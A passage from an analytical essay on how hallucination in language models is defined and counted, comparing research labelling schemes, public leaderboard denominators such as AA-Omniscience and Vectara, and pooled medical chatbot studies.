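- Repeated: Saturn ten times.
- Right once: the same as the scattered set, but with Uranus in place of Mars.
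- Unsure once: Saturn nine times and "I don't know" once.

| Whose sense | Scattered | Repeated | Right once | Unsure once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 10 confabulations | 10 confabulations | 9 confabulations | 9 confabulations |
| Farquhar and colleagues | yes (entropy 1.28) | no (entropy 0) | yes (entropy 1.28) | unclear (entropy 0.33) |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 confabulations | 10 confabulations | 9 confabulations | 9 confabulations |
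| Kim and colleagues | yes | yes | no: semantic illusion | no: expressed uncertainty |

NIST and Wang and colleagues label each answer, so one question can yield ten confabulations. The other two teams give the whole question one label. The scattered set and the set with one right answer have the same entropy because the formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues keep the question's wording fixed and change only the random seed, though they suggest rephrasing as an extension.

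NIST's row matches that of Wang and colleagues only because every wrong answer here is plausible. "Miranda orbits the Eiffel Tower" would be confabulation under NIST's definition but too obvious an error for ReFACT. If all ten questions came in one conversation, even the correct answer, "Uranus", would count under NIST's clause about contradicting earlier statements, because it contradicts the earlier answer "Saturn".

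### How Kim and colleagues label an error

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the original question to the model. If the answer is right, stop.
2. Otherwise, ask again in other wordings that mean the same and add no hints. The full version combines 30 paraphrases with several instructions, such as "Output only the answer", and five settings for randomness.
3. If any answer is right, label the question a semantic illusion.
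4. If none is right but the model admits doubt at least once, label it expressed uncertainty. Both "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe Saturn" qualify.
5. If every answer is wrong and none admits doubt, label it a confabulation.

For ordinary use, Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8.

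The resulting confabulation rate is an upper bound because testing more rewordings can only remove questions from the category. One right answer permanently reclassifies a question as a semantic illusion. For a typical semantic illusion, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the main experiment, answered only about 13% of the rewordings correctly. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance of success, the model would fail ten in a row about 25% of the time and 30 in a row about 1.5% of the time. A study that used ten rewordings would therefore tend to report more confabulation than one that used 30, even for the same model.

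However, a right answer does not prove that the model had the knowledge. A model guessing at random among the eight planets would answer Uranus at least once in ten tries about 74% of the time. Its error would then count as a semantic illusion, even though it had no knowledge of Miranda.

### Expressed uncertainty as a separate category

Kim and colleagues labelled the same wrong answers twice. The first scheme used three instructions that asked for a short answer. The second added a fourth, which ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

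| Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

One extra instruction cut the share of errors counted as confabulations from 36% to 4%, although the model's replies to the original questions were the same. NIST's definition would count every false reply stated without hedging, which is probably close to 100% of the errors in either row.

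An upper bound on knowledge that the model cannot reach must include the questions under expressed uncertainty, because they never produced a right answer either. Kim and colleagues describe the confabulation rate alone as this upper bound. In the second row, including the uncertain questions raises the bound from 4% to 36%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also propose defining hallucination as confident error, but their case for separating it from uncertainty does not depend on this procedure. They argue that models cannot reliably tell their own true answers from their false ones, so if every error counts as a hallucination, a model can lower its hallucination rate only by withholding many correct answers too. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A model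 could instead give the answer and say that it is unsure.

If a model hedges every answer, its hedges don't show which answers are unreliable. Yona and colleagues therefore require the hedge to match the model's internal uncertainty, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Kim and colleagues' labels do not test for this match.

Their labels also don't always fit their reason for the separation, which is that stated doubt warns the reader. In the "unsure once" set, the person who used the original wording saw only "Saturn" and got no warning, yet the question counts as expressed uncertainty. Conversely, if the model first replies "I don't know" and later gets the answer right, the formal definition makes the question a semantic illusion, and hence a hallucination. Labelling each reply separately would avoid both problems, but each question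 would no longer have a single label.

### What the audit adds

In their audit, Kim and colleagues found 32 papers that define hallucination as confident error, but by their classification only 15 of these distinguish it from uncertainty, even partly. They surveyed 24 first authors and found a similar gap between opinion and practice. Nineteen of the 24 also considered it important whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has.

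Few papers test for that. The audit lists 48 papers in which at least some errors needed outside knowledge or retraining to fix. Only seven checked whether the errors survived rewording, although the check may not have applied to some of the others. At least one entry in the audit looks wrong. It lists HalluLens as counting any factual error as a hallucination, but HalluLens explicitly distinguishes the two.

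### Fourteen methods tested by error type

To see whether the split matters in practice, Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered trivia and other short factual questions without documents. Seven of the methods rely on some measure of uncertainty. Their average results follow, where "corrected" means the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

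| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, first labelling scheme | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, first labelling scheme | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors did not get worse between the first row and the second. They received only the original questions, and their overall miss rate, weighted by the share of each error type, is about 35% under both schemes. The second scheme moved most of the confabulations into another category, and the detectors had missed half of those that remained, which a single overall score would not show.

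The evidence that confabulations are harder to detect is still weak. Under the first scheme, these seven methods missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. Under the second, the gap is 14.5 points, but the miss rates for confabulation have a standard deviation of 33.5 points across methods. The category also contains only 4% of the errors.

The difference in correction rates is much clearer, at 29.5% for semantic illusions and 3.9% for confabulations, with standard deviations of about seven points. Some of this gap follows from the definitions. A semantic illusion is an error that at least one rewording fixes, so asking again would correct some of them, while a confabulation has already survived every rewording tried. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not rephrase anything. This shows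 that the categories predict which errors are easy to fix, but not that missing knowledge makes the others hard to fix.

Separating the errors changes which methods look useful. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while those that adjust the model as it writes or check its answer afterwards corrected almost none. Of the seven uncertainty-based detectors, those that look for doubt in the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, while those that use the model's internal state were best at finding confabulations. A test set full of "I don't know" answers would therefore favour the wording-based detectors. These comparisons rest on very small groups, though. Only two detectors use the model's wording, and one of them also belongs to the internal-state group.

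### Evidence from other models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the split between varying and repeated errors more directly. They sampled 15 answers to a single wording of each question and called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. This is stricter than Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation, which allows the wrong answers to differ, but it does not require the error to persist when the question is reworded.

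Across eight combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores were inevitable, because answers that never vary have an entropy of zero. But a detector trained on the model's internal state also did worse on self-consistent errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

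The mix of errors can therefore change a detector's published score. On the same model and questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If both are measured against the same set of correct answers, the AUROC for a mixture is their weighted average. It would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

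That mix probably differs between models, so the test's main limitation is that it covered only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Both are small, and neither could search for an answer. Kim and colleagues used three more models to check how many paraphrases their labels need, but did not re-test the methods on them. The 36% and 62% shares may be quite different for a large model that reasons at length or looks things up.

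Two studies suggest that repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in stronger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that varying errors fell sharply with size, while repeated ("self-consistent") errors held steady or rose slightly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced the number of errors but, in all ten comparisons, raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Such a model's confabulation rate, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, could fall faster than its error rate, because the remaining errors are less likely to vary. Kim and colleagues' rate would not fall for that reason,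 since it does not depend on whether wrong answers match.

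## Leaderboards that report a hallucination rate

Public leaderboards rarely separate repeated errors from varying ones. They usually publish one percentage for each model, which journalists and buyers quote as its hallucination rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* charts a rate of 82% for DeepSeek V3.2 on one leaderboard and 5.3% for an experimental version of the same model on another. Both figures can be right because the two leaderboards set different tasks and divide by different totals.

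### Four tests and their rules

Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, asks each model to summarise a set of articles. A detection program called HHEM scores every summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The articles are private, but DEV.co reports that there are over 7,700 of them, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has a separate column for the share of articles that each model agreed to summarise, which implies that refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate.

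AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A judge model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

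incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This formula does not include correct answers. The grading rules also affect what counts as a hallucination. For a question about which version of a software library introduced a feature, the reference answer is "1.5.0". The judge is instructed to grade "1.5" as incorrect, although the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete. When another model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is the right one, the answer counts as not attempted.

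Google DeepMind's FACTS suite reports accuracy instead of a hallucination rate. Its four tests cover answers based on a supplied document, questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions answered with a search tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that the suite has 3,513 examples, split between public and private sets, and that the data-science platform Kaggle runs the private evaluation.

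HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, evaluates models against their training data, using Wikipedia as a stand-in. It has separate tests for short answers, long answers, and questions about things that do not exist, which a model should decline to answer. On the short-answer test, the hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that the model answers wrongly. Bang and colleagues exclude factual error from their definition of hallucination, but this test looks much like a factuality test in practice, because the judge compares each answer with a Wikipedia article.

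| Test | Task | What counts as a failure | Unit | Denominator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise an article | The article does not support the summary | Summary | Summaries written | HHEM, a trained detector |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer expert questions from memory | The answer conflicts with the reference | Answer | Questions not answered correctly | A language model |
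| FACTS | Use a document, an image, memory or search | Anything short of an accurate response | Response | All prompts | Language models |
| HalluLens, short questions | Answer questions about Wikipedia articles from memory | The answer conflicts with the article | Answer | Questions attempted | A language model |

Subtracting a FACTS score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because the remainder can include refusals and incomplete answers as well as false ones.

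### One set of answers, three rates

Two invented models illustrate the effect of the denominator. Of 100 questions, model A answers 70 correctly and 25 wrongly, and skips 5. Model B answers 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, and skips 40.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B | Lower rate | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 25% | 20% | B | How often a user receives a false answer |
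| Questions attempted | 26% | 33% | A | How often an answer, once given, is false |
| Questions not answered correctly | 83% | 33% | B | How often the model guesses wrongly instead of holding back |

HalluLens uses the middle row and AA-Omniscience the bottom one, so they would rank these two models in opposite orders. Someone who checks every answer might prefer A, which gets far more right. For a user who cannot check, the choice depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

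The main score on AA-Omniscience gives right and wrong answers equal weight, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Skipped questions count as zero, so A scores 45 and B scores 20. B would overtake A only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than six times the credit for a right one. That ratio is plausible for questions about drug doses, though probably not for trivia.

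In defence of the rate in the bottom row, Jackson and colleagues argue that benchmarks based on accuracy alone reward guessing over refusing, because a guess is sometimes right. Leaving out the correct answers shows what a model does when it can't answer correctly, and a small model can do well by declining those questions. But the rate can rise when a model improves. If A learned the answers to the five questions it had skipped, it would give the same number of false answers, but its rate would rise from 83% to 100%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and at one point in 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

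Real models show a similar pattern. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Haiku answered far fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable. Excluding partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

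By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page had a different leader on each of its three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score with 54, Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy with 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate with 4%. The counts behind two of these results follow from the published scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
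|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | 11% | 54 |

The headline "Claude Fable 5.1 hallucinates 69% of the time" would overstate the model's share of wrong answers about threefold, even on questions chosen to be hard.

### The range of 22% to 94%

The most widely quoted figure of this kind is that hallucination rates across 26 leading models range from 22% to 94%. It comes from a chart in the responsible AI chapter of the *AI Index*, which lists Artificial Analysis as the source and AA-Omniscience as the test. Grok 4.20 Beta had the lowest rate and gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest. Stanford HAI prints no formula beside the chart, but Artificial Analysis's published definition, given above, includes only the questions not answered correctly in the denominator.

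The 94% therefore means that when gpt-oss-20B did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 94% of the time, not that 94% of its answers were false. The range also does not describe everyday use, because the benchmark's makers wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

Stanford HAI adds that a lower rate implies a model is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure. The rate supports only the second inference. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the second-lowest rate in the chart, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly at launch.

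The chapter's list of highlights added to the confusion by placing the 22% to 94% range in a paragraph about whether models can tell knowledge from belief, directly before the statement that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. That fall comes from a separate benchmark, KaBLE, which measures how models handle a false statement that the user claims to believe. The United Nations University (UNU) then described the range as a KaBLE result. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) treated the KaBLE results as evidence that the hallucination rates themselves were unstable, and concluded that organisations must assume any output might be confidently wrong. That may be sensible advice, but the two benchmarks measure different things.

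### The same models on two leaderboards

Leaderboards have fewer models in common than their length suggests, partly because they test different versions of the same model. These three comparisons are fairly close.

| Model | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Vectara: 5.3% hallucination rate (experimental version) | AA-Omniscience: 82% hallucination rate |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS: 68.8, first of 15 models | AA-Omniscience: first on accuracy (54%), but an 88% hallucination rate |
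| GPT-5 | FACTS: 61.8, third of 15 models | AA-Omniscience: joint first on accuracy (39%), but an 81% hallucination rate |

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Google DeepMind (2025) published the launch ranking of 15 models. The AA-Omniscience figures for Gemini come from VentureBeat, which also listed lower hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5 (58%) and GPT-5.1 (51%). A buyer who wanted the most factual model in early 2026 could have picked Gemini 3 Pro because of its FACTS score or avoided it because of its hallucination rate. The results don't conflict, because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its rivals but also guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

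The models at the top of Vectara's table are also very different from those at the top of the others. In Stanford HAI's chart of Vectara's table, the 15 best models have hallucination rates from 1.8% to 5.4%. None of them comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and several are small. This is likely because staying close to a supplied article takes much less knowledge than answering an expert question from memory.

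For DeepSeek, the denominator explains only part of the gap. If it was no more accurate on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro, at 54%, then it failed to answer at least 46% of the questions correctly. The 82% rate applies only to those questions, so it amounts to at least about 38% of all questions, which is still about seven times the 5.3%. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects the difference between reading a text and recalling facts from memory.

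A difference between two tests of the same ability is harder to interpret. Vectara runs a second leaderboard that covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries, with a language model as judge. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small have hallucination rates of 16.4% and 17.0% there, compared with 4.1% and 5.1% on the HHEM chart. Both leaderboards measure faithfulness to a supplied source, and Llama is slightly ahead on both, but the rates differ by a factor of three or four. Since the tasks, the texts and the judge are all different, nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed to the gap.

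### Comparing one leaderboard over time

A leaderboard's results can also stop being comparable with its earlier ones. Stanford HAI notes that the best rates on Vectara's leaderboard had been 1.3% to 2.9% a year earlier, and attributes the rise to a different set of models. But Vectara had also changed the test, replacing its detector, HHEM-2.1, with HHEM-2.3 and introducing a new set of articles. Stanford HAI still describes the articles as coming from the public CNN/Daily Mail corpus, whereas Vectara describes its current set as non-public.

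Artificial Analysis warns that scores on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, launched in October 2026, are not directly comparable with scores on the first version. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5.6 Luna also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and the comparison of judges on 900 answers showed that a new judge can change a rate by itself.

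### What happens when scores become one index

The FACTS score is the plain average of four tests. Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8 includes 69.0 for using a supplied document and 46.1 for questions about images, so its scores for memory and search must average about 80. The overall score is of little use to a hospital that wants summaries of patient notes, because three of the four tests measure other tasks.

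The choice of weights can decide the ranking. Artificial Analysis includes two components from AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general score for comparing models. One is accuracy, and the other is 100% minus the hallucination rate. According to VentureBeat, each counted for 6.25% of the index in version 4. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% and the other component for 5%. Applying both sets of weights to the invented models gives the following contributions to the index.

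| | Accuracy | 100% minus hallucination rate | Points, version 4 | Points, version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 17% | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Model B | 40% | 67% | 6.7 | 7.3 |

B is ahead under the old weights and A under the new ones, although neither model's answers have changed. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Smaller revisions matter less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a grading update in August slightly raised scores and left the ranking largely the same.

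In Stanford HAI's two charts, hallucination rates span 3.6 percentage points on Vectara's leaderboard and 72 on AA-Omniscience. If the same models had taken both tests and shown similar spreads, an equally weighted average of the raw rates would rank them almost entirely by AA-Omniscience. DeepSeek's average would be about 44%, which is not the probability of any event a user could observe.

Averaging is defensible when the rates share a denominator and the weights come from an actual workload. Suppose a firm gives model A 900 articles to summarise and 100 questions to answer from memory. If A fails on 5% of the summaries and answers 25% of all the questions wrongly, the firm can expect 45 + 25 = 70 faulty outputs, or 7% of the total. Using the 83% rate instead of 25% would give a prediction of 128. An average can also make sense without a known workload if the model ranking stays the same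 under any reasonable choice of weights, but the index's publishers then need to show this.

Even a sound average lets a model offset falsehoods on one task with strong results on another. In its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis is stricter and gives a piece of work zero if it contains any material hallucination, however good the rest is. The judges check the work against the source documents, so Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination" for a faithfulness error in this test and for a factuality error in another.

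### Putting datasets under one protocol

Researchers who build hallucination detectors had tried to solve a similar problem by standardising the data. In 2022, Or Honovich and colleagues published TRUE, which combined 11 existing datasets of human judgements on summaries, conversations, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. The labels in these datasets ranged from marked words to scores on a scale. The team converted each item to a source text, a second text, and a yes-or-no label for whether the second was consistent with the first. They then scored every detector on all 11 datasets using AUROC.

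This made the detectors comparable, because each was now tested on other developers' data as well as the data its own developers had used. The team found that large entailment models and methods based on generating and answering questions both did well across tasks. In 2023, AggreFact grouped summarisation data by the age of the system that wrote the summaries and found that no detector was best for every group and error type. LLM-AggreFact added output from newer models and answers based on retrieved documents in 2024.

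TRUE's shared format did not remove differences in how its datasets were labelled, because each judgement still came from the original annotators working under their original instructions, including those of Maynez and colleagues. Reducing the labels to yes or no also removed information about how many errors a text contained. The labels recorded only whether one text supports another, so they could not show whether an unsupported statement was true. Failure rates were still not comparable across the datasets, because some consist mostly of consistent texts and others mostly of inconsistent ones, depending on how their creators chose the examples.

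A team that runs the same models through several tests avoids some of these problems because it can set the rules before collecting the answers. FACTS does this for its four tasks. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 37 Chinese and American models on both factual and faithfulness hallucination, and two versions of GPT-5 came first and second. Readers can then see whether a model that does well on one task also does well on the other, although the two results still measure different quantities.

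### When different rates are informative

People who run these leaderboards can fairly reply that different tasks should produce different rates, since a model summarising an article is given the facts that a model answering from memory has to recall. A single protocol that forced the two rates to agree would hide a difference users need to know about. Stanford HAI describes the two scales as not directly comparable, and Jackson and colleagues chose to measure knowledge against authoritative sources rather than measure contradictions with the input or training data.

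The reply holds if readers can attribute the difference to the task. To do so, they need both tests to use the same version of the model, a common denominator, and labelling criteria they can compare. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 69.0 with a document and 46.1 with an image nearly meet these conditions, because one team tested the same model and reported both as accuracy. The difference helps anyone deciding whether to give the model photographs.

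Most comparisons between leaderboards fall short of this, but at least the denominator is easy to fix. If the operators published four counts for each model (correct, partially correct, wrong and not attempted), readers could calculate all three rates. This would have prevented most misreadings of the 94%. People could still dispute what the judge should have marked wrong, and summaries would still need a rule for when one bad sentence makes the whole summary count as wrong.

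## Medical chatbot studies that reviewers could not pool

Reviewers now use meta-analysis, medicine's standard method for averaging the results of separate studies, on chatbot research. They have had more trouble applying it to hallucination rates. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched four databases and kept 21 of the 2,051 records they found. Only five of the 21 report experiments or model tests, and the rest are reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Heydari and Alavi did not pool the results because the sources differed in design, model, setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination.

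A common definition alone would not have made an average possible. One of the five experiments found that a model with access to documents gave a better answer than the same model without them 88.5% of the time. Another found that 75% of the models it tested overlooked reasons not to prescribe a drug, and a third found that an automated check cut hallucinations by 70%. None of these figures is a hallucination rate. The decision not to pool the results is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because scoping reviews are meant to map a field and seldom pool results. Many medical studies outside the 21 do publish a rate, and they show the problem more clearly.

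### What the primary studies counted

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, gave seven models 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms, four times each, and marked every response that contained a hallucination, often a detail invented to support the diagnosis. *AI in conjunctivitis research* counts references instead of responses, as does *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers neurocritical care. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, which covers heart failure, a response fails only if it contains an unsupported or misleading statement that matters clinically. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* looks for invented findings in descriptions of scans. In *Large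 Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, eight models turned the entry criteria of 19 trials into database queries.

| Task | What counted as a failure | Denominator (and rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a difficult case | Any hallucination in the response | 1,876 responses (21.3% to 62.7% by model, 36.5% overall) |
| Cite the medical literature | A fake or inaccurate reference | 300 references on neurocritical care (55.0%) |
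| Answer a question about heart failure | At least one clinically meaningful unsupported statement | 432 responses |
| Describe a scan | An invented imaging finding | 2,520 assessments (74.4%) |
| Write a database query | A faulty query | 760 attempts (32.7%) |

A reviewer who searches for "hallucination rate" will find every result in this table under that name, and may average them without realizing they are not comparable.

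Researchers define a hallucinated reference in at least three ways, although references should be the easiest failures to count because a publication either exists or does not. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as hallucinated only if no such publication exists, and lists real publications with wrong details separately. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* also counts a reference if at least two of its title, first author and year are wrong. The formula in the conjunctivitis study includes every inaccurate reference.

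Counting all inaccurate references, rather than only fabricated ones, can roughly double the rate. Of the 300 neurocritical references, 165 (55.0%) contained some inaccuracy and 85 (28.3%) matched no publication at all. An early study of ChatGPT, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, found that 47% of 115 references were fabricated and another 46% were real but inaccurate, so its rate is either 47% or 93%.

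### Errors per statement and errors per response

If each statement a chatbot makes has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 26% of ten-statement responses will contain at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰). One team could correctly report the model's hallucination rate as 3% by counting statements, and another could correctly report 26% by counting responses. If the responses had 30 statements each, the second figure would be about 60%, although the error rate per statement would still be 3%.

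*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes written by a language model, in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated. This rate is far lower than the 36.5% of diagnostic responses in Yang and colleagues' study, but it is counted per sentence. If errors were independent, a note of 30 such sentences would contain at least one hallucinated sentence about 36% of the time.

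A reviewer who knows how many statements each response contains still cannot convert between the share of wrong statements and the share of responses with an error without knowing whether errors cluster. If 3% of statements are wrong and each response contains ten, the share of responses with an error could be as low as 3%, if every faulty response is entirely wrong, or as high as 30%, if no response contains more than one error.

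Real data from two studies fall at different points in that range, so no single conversion factor would have worked for both. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 question-and-answer pairs, taken from 400 conversations of two pairs each. If the errors had been independent, 53% of conversations would have contained at least one, but only 40.8% did, so errors tended to occur in the same conversations. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents used an AI search tool while reading brain scans. Hallucinations occurred in 5.1% of queries and 12.4% of patient cases, with an average of 2.44 queries per case. Independent errors would have affected about 12% of cases, so these errors hardly clustered.

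The choice of denominator causes trouble in medicine, as it does on leaderboards. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports 42 hallucinated warnings, each about a different prescription. They amount to 19.7% of the 213 prescriptions the system checked, or 41.6% of the 101 warnings it raised, which is the figure a pharmacist needs when deciding whether to trust a warning.

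### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The simplest kind of meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true rate and that the results differ only by chance. Few people would believe this of chatbot studies. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true rate, and that these true rates are scattered around a mean:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the rate that study i observed, μ is the mean of the true rates, uᵢ is the distance between μ and that study's true rate, and eᵢ is sampling error. The analyst estimates the variance of the true rates, written τ² (tau squared), and gives each study the weight

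wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

where vᵢ is the variance due to sampling, which is small for a large study. If τ² is much larger than the sampling variances, all studies count almost equally, whatever their size.

Six early studies of ChatGPT's citations show the effect. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* adds their results together and finds that 51% of the 732 citations were fabricated. The weights below are calculated from its figures, using untransformed percentages.

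| Field | Citations | Fabricated | Weight, assuming one true rate | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 18 | 94% | 9% | 17% |
| Medicine | 59 | 69% | 7% | 17% |
| Radiology | 343 | 64% | 38% | 17% |
| Medicine | 19 | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Medicine | 115 | 47% | 12% | 17% |
| Medicine | 178 | 17% | 32% | 17% |

The random-effects average is about 58% (95% confidence interval roughly 34% to 82%). It is seven points above the simple total because the radiology study and the study with the lowest rate lose most of their influence.

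I-squared, or I², estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance would produce. The analyst first calculates Q, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the average (the one that assumes a single true rate), divided by that result's sampling variance. If chance alone were at work, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one, known as the degrees of freedom (df). Then

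I² = (Q − df) / Q

with negative values set to zero. For the six citation studies, Q is about 248 and df is 5, so I² is about 98%. Analysts often convert the percentages to log-odds first, which here gives an average of 56% and an I² of 95%. Either way, chance explains almost none of the spread.

I² is a proportion, so it does not show how far apart the true rates are. Large studies have little sampling error, so even modest differences between them can produce a high I². *Large language model use in clinical oncology* misreads its I² of 0% as a sign of substantial variability, when 0% means no more variation than chance would produce. The figure is probably also wrong, because accuracy for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied widely across those studies. For GPT-3.5, the mean was 63.6% and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a spread that wide only if a typical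 study had asked four or five questions.

### What I-squared cannot distinguish

Reviewers have pooled accuracy more readily than hallucination, though Yoon, Lyu and colleagues did meta-analyse hallucination incidence in answers to oncology questions in *Navigating artificial intelligence (AI) accuracy*. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pools 39 studies and gives a mean accuracy of 63.7%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 67% and an I² of 91.5%. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true rate would probably fall, is 30% to 92%, so the mean, though quite precise, is of little use for predicting the next study's result.

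*Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* pools 19 studies and reports 76.2% accuracy with an I² of 67.2%. It attributes the variation partly to differences in how the studies graded answers. One used a four-point accuracy scale, while another scored completeness, correctness and comprehensiveness from 0 to 1. The dental studies used exam questions, which normally come with an answer key. That leaves much less room for different definitions of a correct answer, yet their I² is higher. I² alone therefore cannot show whether the pooled studies used different definitions.

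Mixed definitions alone can make results vary, as the neurocritical references illustrate. If ten teams each checked the same 300 references, five might count any inaccuracy and report 55.0%, while the other five counted only non-existent publications and reported 28.3%. A reviewer who pooled the ten results with a random-effects model would get an average of about 42% and an I² of about 96%. All of the apparent variation would come from the definitions, and 42% would not be the rate of either kind of error.

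Real differences in performance can produce the same statistics:

- **Topic:** in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.
- **Model:** *Trust, truth and transparency* found no hallucinated references from five of nine AI systems answering questions about surgery, and 34% from Grok 3.
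- **Access to documents:** giving models the relevant clinical guideline cut hallucination from 42% to 4% in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*.
- **Prompt:** in the radiology study, adding the patient's clinical context to the prompt lowered the share of assessments with invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%.

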